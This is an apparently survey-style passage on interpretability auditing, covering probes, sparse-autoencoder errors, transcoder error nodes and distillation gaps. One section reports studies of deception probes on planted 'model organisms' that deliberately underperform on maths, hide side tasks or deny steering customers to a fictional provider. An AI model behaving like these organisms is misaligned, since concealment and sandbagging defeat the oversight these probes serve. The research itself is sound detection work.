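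Nanda and colleagues also edited the board more simply, by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations. This cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly fewer than with the earlier method. They warned against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model, because black and white seem natural to a person watching the game but don't suit a network that always predicts the next player's move.

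The gap of almost 19 points between the two kinds of probe in 2022 therefore reflected a real internal model of the board, but it was misleading about that model's form. It revealed a mechanism behind an already known ability, and it appeared only because someone thought to test for a board. The corrected account doesn't fully explain why, in the second half of a game, the network often settled on the legal moves before the layer where the full board became readable. The network may also have had a shortcut that doesn't need the whole board.

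Later studies support the main finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the relabeled probe works even on a single-layer version of the model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. It used a different method to look for the board layout and describes the results as more direct evidence than the earlier probes provided.

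### Circles and onions

Relabeling does not always reduce a property to one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. They call a multi-dimensional representation *irreducible* if no rotation or shift splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. To find candidates, they grouped similar directions in an SAE's dictionary and examined the activations each group reconstructed.

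Whether a linear probe fails on a circular representation depends on what the probe has to predict. If the days of the week are numbered from 0 to 6 and day k is placed at the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7), a linear regression that predicts the number from the two coordinates accounts for only about 66% of its variation, because the number jumps from 6 back to 0 while the circle continues smoothly. A linear classifier that chooses among the seven days makes no mistakes, because each day lies farthest out in its own direction. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in the sense of lying in a flat, low-dimensional part of the activation space, and dispute only the claim that one dimension is enough.

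In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás and colleagues (2024) give a stronger counterexample. They trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time into a memory of fixed size, to repeat a sequence. The smallest networks stored tokens by magnitude instead of direction, in layers like those of an onion. In a much simplified example, a network stores two yes-or-no facts a and b, coded as 1 or 0, in the single number a + 0.1b. The four possible values are 0, 0.1, 1 and 1.1. One threshold can read a, but b is "yes" at 0.1 and 1.1 and "no" at 0 and 1, so no single threshold can read it. To read b, a decoder has to work out a first and subtract it. Networks with 128 or more units learned to store each position in its own linear subspace instead, which suggests that networks are more likely to store tokens by magnitude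 when they lack room.

Large models may face the same shortage if they represent more properties than they have dimensions. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of this idea, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report that when two rarely active features share one dimension, a linear decoder can recover at most half of the variation in each, while a simple nonlinear decoder approaches perfect recovery as the features become rarer. For example, if one feature raises the value along that dimension and the other lowers it, you can tell from the sign which feature is active, unless both are. A linear probe would also do well at detecting whether the first feature is active, so the gap appears when the probe has to estimate how strong the feature is.

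Recent work finds that a model can have a circular representation without using it to compute. Engels and colleagues had earlier intervened on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and concluded that the models use their circles to answer questions such as which day comes a certain number of days after another. But in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" by first adding 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The model combines the two inputs at layer 18, but a circle for the answer becomes reliably readable only at layers 22 to 25.

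They showed this by *patching*, which means copying part of the activation from one run of the model into another. When they copied it from the August question into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. (It sometimes answered 114, perhaps because months never require it to keep track of the hundreds.) When they patched activations from month questions that the model had answered wrongly, such as twenty months after October, they got the correct sum in 63% of interventions. The model could often do the addition but then failed to convert the result into a month, which testing only its final answers would not show.

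### What deception probes have missed

Probes matter most to auditors when they test for something a model may conceal, such as whether it is lying. Their recent results are mixed, and most of the failures have had ordinary causes.

Some failures come from the choice of threshold. Researchers usually set a probe's threshold so that it flags 1% or 2% of harmless cases. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes for falsification by AI agents that use software tools. One had an excellent AUC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false-alarm rate and 18.9% at 1%. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, re-examined a well-known 2025 probe with a reported detection rate of 96% at a 1% false-alarm rate. After the researchers corrected a discrepancy in how the code set the threshold, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

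Unsuitable training data explain more probe failures. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single general-purpose probe improved AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact improved it by 0.108. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes mainly on one collection of lies and tested them on four others. Linear probes had an average AUC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, and probes that could use products of two activation entries averaged 0.42. Probes trained on examples from the test collections averaged 0.93, although these used activations taken after a follow-up question. On one collection, in which models denied having hazardous knowledge that they did have, the transferred linear probe had an AUC of about 0.13. Reversing its scores would give 0.87, so the probe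 had found a relevant direction but with the wrong sign.

The labels can also be wrong. Cooney and colleagues count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes the opposite, and they found little evidence of such beliefs in many existing *model organisms*, models that researchers train to have a known hidden behavior. When they used another model to check one popular set of supposed lies, its judgments contradicted 34% of the labels. They then trained 13 organisms of their own whose written reasoning mentions the hidden behavior while their answers deny it. One type deliberately does badly at maths questions in English. The probe from 2025 had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers) of 0.85 on models told to lie, but 0.52 on these organisms, where guessing gives 0.50. Its AUC fell only to 0.75, so it still ranked many lies above honest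 answers, although its cutoff was no longer useful.

That looked like a serious failure until October 2026, when Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, in *Telling FIBS*, tested probes on seven of the same types of organism and one new one. They trained the probes on about 153,000 conversations, and their strongest designs read several layers and many tokens at once. On five of the eight organisms, a probe separated false denials from true ones with an AUC between 0.904 and 0.997, so the information had been in the activations all along. It was not very well hidden either, since simply comparing the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and denying a lie had a median AUC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

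More flexible probes explain only part of the improvement. In a separate test on agents with a secret side task, the four probe designs scored within 0.05 of one another on most of the larger models. The exception was Kimi K3, where linear probes scored 0.89, probes with a hidden layer 0.94, and those that also read across layers and tokens 0.98. Adding training data kept improving the results, up to the full dataset.

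One of the probe's misses may reflect what the model believed. The probe scored only 0.63 on the organism that does badly at maths, but 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behavior. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model does not necessarily believe it has this goal when someone asks about it out of context. Yet Cooney and colleagues had found that organisms of this type reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions. A model can therefore pursue a goal in one setting while a lie detector finds nothing in another. The new organism, which steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, behaved similarly. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to those customers, but only 2% of the same denials to users of the free version, for whom it had no such goal.

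All these hidden behaviors were planted, so the researchers knew what to look for. The misses helped them improve their data, labels and cutoffs, and in one case better understand when a model represents its goal, but did not reveal an ability that nobody had suspected.

### From readable to used

A nonlinear probe's lead over a linear one is evidence about the model only if it exceeds the same probes' lead on a control. In Hewitt and Liang's second task, predicting which other word each word depends on grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer beat the nearest equivalent of a linear probe by 3.3 points on the real version but by 10.6 points on the random version, so memorisation could account for the whole 3.3-point lead. In Othello-GPT, the lead was 18.7 points on the trained network and 1.3 on the random one. Such a lead shows that the activations contain the information but that a linear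 formula cannot read it under the chosen labels. It doesn't show that a linear formula would fail under other labels, or that the model uses the information.

Only an intervention can show that a model uses the information a probe detects, and deleting the probe's direction is not enough. *Refit the Probe* argues that removing a single direction does not test whether the model needs the information, because a newly trained probe may find it elsewhere in the same activations. Moustafa and colleagues removed one direction after another, but this did not consistently eliminate the signal for deception, which suggests that the signal is spread over many directions. Deletion can also make unused information look used, because an edit that merely damages the model will change its answers too.

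A stronger test is to replace the stored value with another and predict the exact result in advance. Othello-GPT passed when its moves became legal on the altered board, and Llama-3.1-8B passed when an unrelated sum came out as 14. Random damage would rarely produce those particular answers. The size of the edit also matters. Feucht and colleagues had to make the edit ten times as strong as the model's own signal to steer Llama by setting its number code directly, which they take as a sign that later layers may use more than this code. The corresponding test for a deception probe would be to shift the activations along the probe's direction and see whether false denials turn into admissions while true denials stay the same.

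## What is in the part of a model's activations that sparse autoencoders miss?

Unlike a probe, which can find only properties that someone has thought to name, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so its dictionary may contain features nobody was looking for. But it never accounts for the whole activation. Shi and colleagues list a 2024 case in which dictionaries of up to 33.5 million features explained at least 65% of the variation in the middle-layer activations of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers call the unexplained remainder, up to 35% in this case, "dark matter".

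### From activation to error

Let h be an activation. The SAE first computes a much longer list of numbers z, and then rebuilds the activation from it:

z = σ(W_enc (h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets nearly all the entries of z to zero. In one common design, TopK, it keeps only the k largest. Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and each nonzero entry of z is the amount of that direction to add. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to make

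‖h − ĥ‖² + S(z)

small on average, where S is a penalty for having many or large active entries. (TopK limits their number directly and needs no penalty.)

The usual summary of the size of the reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ, is the *fraction of variance unexplained*, or FVU:

FVU = (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than always returning the average.

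An SAE can have a low FVU and still miss information that the model needs. Suppose h = (3, 4, 0.5) and the dictionary has directions only for the first two entries. The SAE returns (3, 4, 0), and the squared length of the error is about 1% of the squared length of h. If a later layer reads only the last entry, the reconstruction has removed everything that layer uses.

### How far a linear formula can predict the error

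Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error itself in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They used SAEs that other researchers had already released. They ran Google's Gemma 2 (2 billion and 9 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage, which SAEs reconstruct more easily, and kept about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions to 150,000 of these and tested them on the other 97,000.

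One regression predicted the squared length of the SAE's error from the activation h. It explained between 0.70 and 0.95 of the variation (its R²) across models, layers and SAEs. Another predicted the error vector itself, with an average R² between 0.15 and 0.72. The vector was harder to predict for SAEs that had larger dictionaries or used more features at a time.

A linear function of h predicts the error surprisingly well. Some predictability is expected, because the SAE computes ĥ from h, so a flexible enough predictor would get e exactly right. SAEs return vectors that are slightly too short, by about 10% in this case, which adds a scaled-down copy of h to the error. This doesn't fully explain the result, because the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with h, where 1 would mean the same direction. The full activation also predicted the error's length much better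 than simpler predictors did, such as the activation's length or the token the model was reading, except in the first few layers, where the token alone did better.

According to the paper's abstract, a linear formula can predict about half of the error vector. Shi and colleagues point out that the reported R² is an average over the vector's entries, some of which vary much more than others, so it need not equal the predictable share of the vector's total variation. They add that predictable structure is not the same as interpretable features, so the error can be structured without containing an unnoticed ability.

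Engels and colleagues also tested whether a small SAE's errors predict a larger SAE's errors on the same text. They estimated the larger SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying the small SAE's squared error by a single constant. The estimates were good, though less so for SAEs that were far apart in size. Large SAEs therefore have high error on mostly the same tokens as small ones. An auditor can use a small SAE to find the passages that SAEs reconstruct poorly, but switching to a larger one probably won't fix the problem.

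### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

If B is the matrix that best predicts the error from h, then

e = Bh + r

where Bh is the *linear error* and r is the *nonlinear error*. In a middle layer of each Gemma model, with the number of active features held fixed, r stayed at roughly the same share of the total variance as the dictionary grew, while Bh shrank. Engels and colleagues infer that whatever a larger dictionary learns must come out of Bh. They call this portion *absent features*. Some linear error would remain even with a very large dictionary, if the trends continue.

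Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve for the larger Gemma model, where m is the number of features in the dictionary:

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 · m^(−0.317)

By this formula, a dictionary of 16,384 features leaves 31% of the variance unexplained, and one of about a million leaves 22%. The formula puts the minimum at 18.6%, however large the dictionary. That floor is extrapolated from the sizes tested, and a different kind of dictionary might not have it.

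| Part of the error | What happens as the dictionary grows | What an auditor can try |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features | Shrinks | A larger SAE, or one trained on the relevant kind of text |
| Remaining linear error | Persists, by extrapolation | A linear probe on the full activation, if there is a property to test |
| Nonlinear error | Stays roughly constant in the middle layers | Interventions, since the SAE may have created part of it |

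Absent features are the most promising of these for someone who hopes to find an uncatalogued concept. To test whether the nonlinear part is less promising, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of one SAE's error. They found small differences. The SAE for the nonlinear part left about 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part. Its features were also about five percentage points less interpretable, measured by whether a language model could use a feature's description to predict when it would be active.

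Another test used the squared length of each part of the error. If a vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features, each with about the same strength whenever it is active, its squared length is roughly a sum of one fixed term per active feature, which a linear formula can compute. A linear formula predicted the squared length of the linear error better than that of the nonlinear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer features of the usual kind.

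When the researchers added each part of the error back to the reconstruction and ran the rest of the model, each part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. This doesn't settle whether r contains information from the model or is an artifact of the SAE. If the SAE puts something spurious into ĥ, the same thing appears in e with the opposite sign, so adding e back cancels it, which also improves the predictions.

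Two further attempts to shrink r help show where it comes from. A better algorithm for choosing the active features reduced the total FVU by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so poor choice of features was not the main cause. The outputs of SAEs on earlier components of the model predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, so some of what one SAE misses is evidently available in another.

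### Are these errors unusually damaging?

In early 2024 Wes Gurnee, an interpretability researcher, replaced activations in the language model GPT-2 with their sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructions. This changed the model's next-token probabilities much more than replacing the activations with random points at the same distance from the originals. If SAE errors were random, the two replacements should have had similar effects. The result therefore suggested that SAEs systematically omit information the model uses, which would make the errors an unusually good place to look for hidden abilities.

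Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the measurement but attributed most of the excess damage to the comparison with random directions. Activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Random directions are chosen without regard to this, so much of the resulting change is in directions where activations hardly vary. As a fairer baseline, they moved each activation along the difference between two others, using either real activations or random ones with the same average and pattern of variation. Across about 2 million tokens, these moves generally did about as much damage as the SAE, and at layer 6 the two were almost equal. Results at other layers differed considerably, and the paper does not explain why.

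An earlier attempt at a fairer baseline moved the activation toward another activation. Lee and Heimersheim show that this baseline is unfair in the opposite way, because it also subtracts part of the original activation, which is especially disruptive.

So the error does about as much harm as an ordinary difference between two activations. Such a difference consists of whatever the model represents about one text and not another, and it does more harm than pure noise would. But Gurnee's comparison no longer supports the idea that SAEs disproportionately omit important content, because that conclusion depended on the null model, as it did with the random copies of BERT.

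Other measurements confirm that the size of an error is a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. End-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output instead of the activation, generally have large reconstruction errors but change the model's predictions little. Shi and colleagues report a case in which an ordinary SAE used 593 features to represent the direction with the greatest variance, while an end-to-end SAE used two. Changing the activation along that direction had no effect on the model after the first token.

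They also describe an experiment that split the activation for a concept into a small component, tied to the words the model might produce, and the remainder. The small component accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance. When researchers swapped it for the same component of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did this in 5% of trials. The experiment did not use SAE errors, so it doesn't show how often a dictionary misses such a component.

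*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tests the connection more directly, with six SAEs at one place in Gemma-3 1B. Across three simple language tasks, FVU barely correlated with mistakes about the direction of the features' joint effect on the output (−0.11 to −0.01). A measure of how well individual features' effects explain their combined effect correlated more strongly with those mistakes (0.27 to 0.43). An auditor who ranks prompts by FVU may be ranking them by something that hardly matters to the model's behavior.

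### What researchers have recovered from the error

The clearest evidence that the error contains useful information comes from privacy research. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) tests whether someone can tell from a model's activations that a particular document was in its fine-tuning data. The paper splits each activation into the reconstruction ĥ and the error e, and trains a separate detector on each. In controlled tests on Pythia models, detectors did worse with the reconstruction, and the error supplied much of the lost signal. Detectors did better on the error than on the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE, which covered six model families. Differences in document length, vocabulary or the magnitude of the activations did not explain this result, and it did not appear when the labels were shuffled.

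A search of the dictionary alone would therefore miss some of the evidence, and deleting features to make a model forget a document may leave traces of it behind. But the error contains only information that was already in the full activation, h, because h determines it. An auditor who already knows what to look for can train a detector on h. The error is more useful when the auditor has no label to train on and needs to know what the dictionary has left out.

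Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, used it in roughly this way. They took a general SAE, froze it, and trained a second SAE on its errors, using only text from one specialised domain. The second dictionary had 1,024 features and used about five at a time. The combined reconstruction is ĥ + ê, where ê is the second SAE's estimate of the first one's error. The table gives the share of variance explained on each domain:

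| Domain | Qwen 2.5 7B, general SAE | With second SAE | Llama 3.1 8B, general SAE | With second SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 0.657 | 0.713 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.756 |

The largest gain was for Russian text in Qwen, where the model's cross-entropy with the reconstruction in place also fell from 4.716 to 2.060. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The extra features made almost no difference on general text. They were also less similar to the old features than features added by other methods of extending the dictionary, so the second SAE was not just relearning the first one's features.

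Koriagin and colleagues had trained the general SAE for Qwen on educational web pages from a mainly English collection, so it did badly on Russian. Lack of suitable data is an ordinary cause of such a gap, and this gap is no reason to think that Qwen's Russian was a hidden ability. The experiment shows that researchers can use a gap like this to find features the general SAE lacked, if they choose the right texts. It does not show that the error would have led the team to Russian if they had never thought of it themselves.

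Training on the error may not be essential either. Adding 1,024 randomly initialised features to the old dictionary and training only those gave the same explained variance on UN debates (0.774), with 64 active features per token instead of 61. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) repeats the residual step without choosing a domain. It trains SAEs in sequence, each on what the previous ones left unexplained, which discourages them from relearning the same features.

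### Why a sparse dictionary leaves things out

SAEs miss some features because they are rare. A feature that appears in one token out of a million adds very little to the average error, even if it is strong when it appears, so learning it barely improves the training objective. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on artificial data with known features. When some features were much more frequent than others, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent, yet the SAEs reconstructed the data well. An SAE could therefore easily miss a behavior that depends on a rare trigger, even if its average FVU is low.

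Frequent content can disappear too, if the model spreads it over many directions. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analyse a simplified activation

h = a·v + b·g

where v is one direction that marks a cue, such as the word "wait", and g is random content spread evenly over n other directions, all perpendicular to one another and to v. The average squared length of g is 1. They give the SAE a perfect dictionary with one entry for each direction. The sparsity penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute values in z.

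The best code then moves the amount along every direction toward zero by λ/2, and drops any amount smaller than that. The cue survives if a is well above λ/2. The rest of the content has a typical size of only b/√n along each direction, which falls below the threshold as n grows. With u = λ√n/(2b), the theorem states that

average squared length recovered from the spread-out content ≤ b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u

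so the upper limit falls exponentially with n.

For example, let a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, which makes the cue and the other content equally strong and puts the threshold at 0.25. The SAE returns the cue with a strength of 0.75, and so keeps 56% of its squared length. On average, it returns about 42% of the other content's squared length if that content is spread over 4 directions, but about 0.2% if it is spread over 100, in which case nearly all of it ends up in the error.

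Ma and colleagues present this as motivation, since real SAEs learn imperfect dictionaries from messier data. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features that responded most selectively to reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of these also became active when the researchers inserted a few associated words into text without reasoning. For the others, a language model wrote counterexamples, including paraphrases of reasoning that left the feature inactive. No feature met all the criteria for tracking reasoning itself. The experiments show that a dictionary can include a feature labeled "reasoning" without describing the reasoning, but they do not establish that the missing content is in the error.

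Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a condition for leaving a concept out. Take a feature in the dictionary with direction w, and a missing concept with direction u, strength s and variance σ². The dictionary can be optimal only if

−cos(w, u) lies within the range of (λ/σ²) · (s − average of s) while the feature is off

Here λ is again the strength of the sparsity penalty. If the missing concept varies widely while the feature is off, the range is broad and the concept can stay in the error. A stronger penalty broadens the range further. But suppose the dictionary has a feature for "dog" and the missing concept is "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the range shrinks to a single number, which −cos(w, u) will almost never equal. Training can then reduce the loss by mixing some of the "labrador" direction into the "dog" feature.

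By this logic, an ability that operates independently of every feature in the dictionary can remain in the error, but a special case of a known concept may end up inside that concept's feature, with a label that is too general. An auditor who inspected only the error could miss that special case. The condition applies to an idealised dictionary and is necessary but not sufficient. It can also be used to check whether an SAE suits a given text. When Dorrell applied a GPT-2 SAE trained on web pages to other datasets, the clearest violations involving the error came from whitespace in computer code, for which the dictionary lacked adequate features.

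Finally, some content may suit sparse coding poorly because it is active nearly all the time. Engels and colleagues had suggested giving SAEs a small additional channel for such content. *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* (Deng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) added a 24-dimensional channel to SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. The channel reduced the number of features that were active on a large share of tokens by up to 84%. Deleting what the channel had absorbed raised the model's cross-entropy 7.5-fold, compared with 2.8-fold for deleting the 24 directions of greatest variance. Deleting the absorbed content also reduced accuracy at identifying a question's topic from 98.7% to chance.

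Ordinary SAEs had spread this component over many features, so deleting the 787 features most closely aligned with it raised cross-entropy only 2.9-fold. An auditor who deletes a dictionary's features in small groups to test whether they matter could therefore underestimate how much the model depends on what those features represent together.

### Error nodes: unexplained steps in a computation

SAEs describe what a layer contains. To follow how a model reaches an answer, researchers often use a *transcoder*, which learns to reproduce a feed-forward network's output from its input and, like an SAE, has only a few features active at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), from Anthropic, replaced the feed-forward networks of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to several later layers. The researchers used it to build *attribution graphs*, in which the nodes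 are the features active on one prompt and the edges estimate how strongly each feature influences other features and the output.

The transcoder's errors would accumulate from layer to layer, so the researchers correct for them. For the prompt being studied, they compute the difference between each feed-forward network's output and the transcoder's, and add it to the transcoder's output as a constant called an *error node*. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the corrected model behaves exactly like the original, but only on that input, because the errors are different for every input. Since the error nodes guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the transcoder's features account for the answer.

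Error nodes in these graphs, like input tokens, have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. If the model computed something important in the part that the transcoder missed, the result would appear in the graph without a label or any record of how it was computed.

Shi and colleagues report how much of the 18-layer model's computation passes through error nodes. The *replacement score* is the share of paths from input to output, weighted by strength, that avoid error nodes. With 10 million features, the score was 0.61, so 39% of the weighted influence passed through at least one error node. With the same number of features in separate transcoders for each layer, the score was 0.37, so 63% passed through at least one.

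Most of that improvement seems to come from shorter paths. With the cross-layer transcoder, the *completeness score*, which considers individual edges instead of whole paths, rose only from 0.78 to 0.80, but the average path shortened from 3.7 steps to 2.3, leaving fewer steps at which to meet an error. If we roughly treat the completeness score as the chance of avoiding an error at each step, 0.78^3.7 is about 0.40 and 0.80^2.3 is about 0.60, close to the measured replacement scores. The 39% therefore depends heavily on how the researchers drew the graph, and it is not the share of the model's abilities that remains unexplained. For a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

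*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tests transcoders against the model's own neurons, the individual units of its feed-forward networks. It keeps only a limited number of neurons active and calculates the same score on 30 prompts. With between 10 and 100 active units, one publicly released family of transcoders did better than the neurons, but transcoders of the TopK design did not. So a large flow through error nodes may mean only that the transcoder is no better than the neurons it replaced.

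Removing the error nodes shows how much a graph depends on them. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Marks and colleagues, who built similar graphs from SAE features. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the resulting model and limited how well it could perform. Removing those in the attention steps and feed-forward networks did less harm.

The missing part might contain a step the model needs, or the later layers might work badly on activations unlike any they normally receive. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could patch the missing part of one prompt's activations into another's and see whether the model's answer changes to the one for the first prompt. Feucht and colleagues did similar patching with activations from month questions.

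## What does a distilled student's shortfall show?

A distilled student is harder to interpret than a dictionary of features because its internal workings are as opaque as the teacher's. But it can replace the teacher entirely. Both models return a full set of probabilities for any input, so an auditor can always measure the gap between them. When a smaller student copies most of the teacher's behavior, the part it fails to copy may reveal abilities that depend on the teacher's size, but students also fall short for many other reasons, and some do so even when they are large enough to copy the teacher exactly.

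### Training a student and scoring the copy

For one input, let z_T and z_S be the teacher's and the student's scores for each possible answer. The usual distillation loss is

L = −τ² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ, with p = softmax(z_T/τ) and q = softmax(z_S/τ)

The *temperature* τ controls how much the teacher's less favoured answers matter. A value above 1 flattens both distributions, which gives those answers more weight. At τ = 1, minimising this loss is the same as minimising KL(p‖q), since the two differ only by an amount that depends solely on the teacher. Developers often add a second term that rewards correct answers, but researchers who study fidelity usually leave it out so that the student learns only from the teacher.

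Two measures of fidelity are common. *Top-1 agreement* is the share of test inputs on which teacher and student rank the same answer first. *Average KL divergence* is the mean of KL(p‖q) over the test inputs at τ = 1. It takes every answer into account.

Top-answer disagreement and KL divergence can give conflicting rankings of how far a student is from its teacher. Suppose the teacher gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. They agree on the top answer, but the KL divergence is 0.42. If the teacher gives two answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and the student reverses them, they disagree on the top answer, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. An auditor who counts disagreements would flag only the second case, although the student's probabilities differ much more from the teacher's in the first.

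Agreement between two models also rises with their accuracy, even if neither was trained to copy the other. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, give the example of three independently trained models that are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70% because both are usually right. To correct for this, they also train a student on an unrelated teacher as a null model and check how well it agrees with the original teacher.

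### An identical student that still fails

The simplest way to test whether a student falls short because it lacks capacity is to give it the same architecture as the teacher. An exact copy is then possible in principle, because the student could learn the same weights.

In an easy case, Stanton and colleagues trained a small network on 200 images of handwritten digits, then distilled it into a second network of the same architecture using a much larger set of images. The two networks agreed on over 99% of test images. With a bigger network and photographs in 100 categories, agreement stayed below 80%, even with the largest distillation set they tried. When the distillation set was small, the student was more accurate than the teacher, so some of their disagreements must have been the teacher's mistakes.

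Similar gaps also appeared with another architecture, a larger image collection and a text task. Two explanations remained. The training examples might not have been enough to specify the teacher's behavior, or the training procedure might have failed to find a student that closely matched the teacher.

Better training data increased the student's agreement with its teacher only a little. When the teacher was a committee of five networks, the best of many ways to vary the training images raised agreement to 86%. Students of an unrelated teacher often agreed with the committee nearly as well, which means much of that 86% came from the student and the committee both giving the right answer.

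The training procedure was the larger problem. In a simplified experiment, a student with the same architecture as its teacher disagreed with it even on the images used to train the student. It matched the teacher on 79% of them after 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000. The researchers then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up a quarter of the mixture, the student still ended up a poor copy, but at three eighths it reached nearly 100% agreement. The student was therefore capable of matching the teacher closely, but ordinary training achieved this only from a starting point close to a good solution.

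These were image classifiers from 2021, and today's language models differ from them in many ways. The result is still a useful baseline because a 20-point gap appeared between two networks with the same capacity. Larger students did not close the gap either, so a gap that remains after an auditor enlarges the surrogate may still come from how the surrogate was trained.

### Does a closer copy perform better?

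Studies from 2025 disagree about how fidelity relates to ability, partly because they vary different things. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) varied the amount of training data. It compared pairs of students trained on the same examples, one to copy the teacher and one to predict the correct labels. With a tenth of the data in one image task, the label-trained student reached 35% accuracy and the distilled one 61%. With all the data, distillation added only two percentage points. Across dataset sizes, distillation raised accuracy more when it raised the student's agreement with the teacher more, but agreement never reached 100%.

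Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, compared language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Distillation raised the smallest models' average scores by up to 10%, but students that agreed more with their teachers were mostly no more accurate. On two of six sets of maths problems they were significantly less accurate, with rank correlations between agreement and accuracy of −0.63 and −0.37. Students whose written reasoning resembled the teacher's also did no better.

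The teacher's probabilities still mattered a great deal. Adding heavy random noise to the teacher's scores cut one student's accuracy on maths problems from 56% to 6%. Students therefore learn something from their teachers that helps them solve problems, but they don't necessarily solve them the same way. An auditor who finds that a student reaches answers differently from its teacher can't conclude from this alone that the student lacks an ability the teacher has.

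### How much shortfall do size and data predict?

Some shortfall is normal for any small model, so what needs explaining is the excess over the usual amount. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, provide a way to estimate it. They trained and distilled language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a formula for the student's cross-entropy L_S on ordinary text:

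L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here L_T is the teacher's cross-entropy, N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trained on. L̃_S is the cross-entropy the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same amount of text, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. The last factor shrinks as the student grows or trains on more data. The earlier factors describe how the gap depends on the teacher's quality, and they allow for a *capacity gap*, where a better teacher produces a worse student beyond some point.

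The formula matched the measured values to within about 1%, including for students stronger than those used to fit it. Its only measure of what the teacher can do is L_T, and once L_T was known, the teacher's size and training data made no further difference. So one can predict the average shortfall closely without knowing anything about the teacher's particular abilities.

There are good reasons not to read too much into this. The teachers had the same general design and learned from the same collection of English web pages, so they had little opportunity to develop unusual abilities. A 1% margin is also too wide to reveal that a student lacks a rare skill. At a cross-entropy of 2.3, the margin is 0.023 per token. If a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and the student's loss on those tokens is higher by 3, lacking the skill adds only 0.0003 to the average loss, nearly 80 times less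 than the margin. A student could lack dozens of such skills and still be within the margin.

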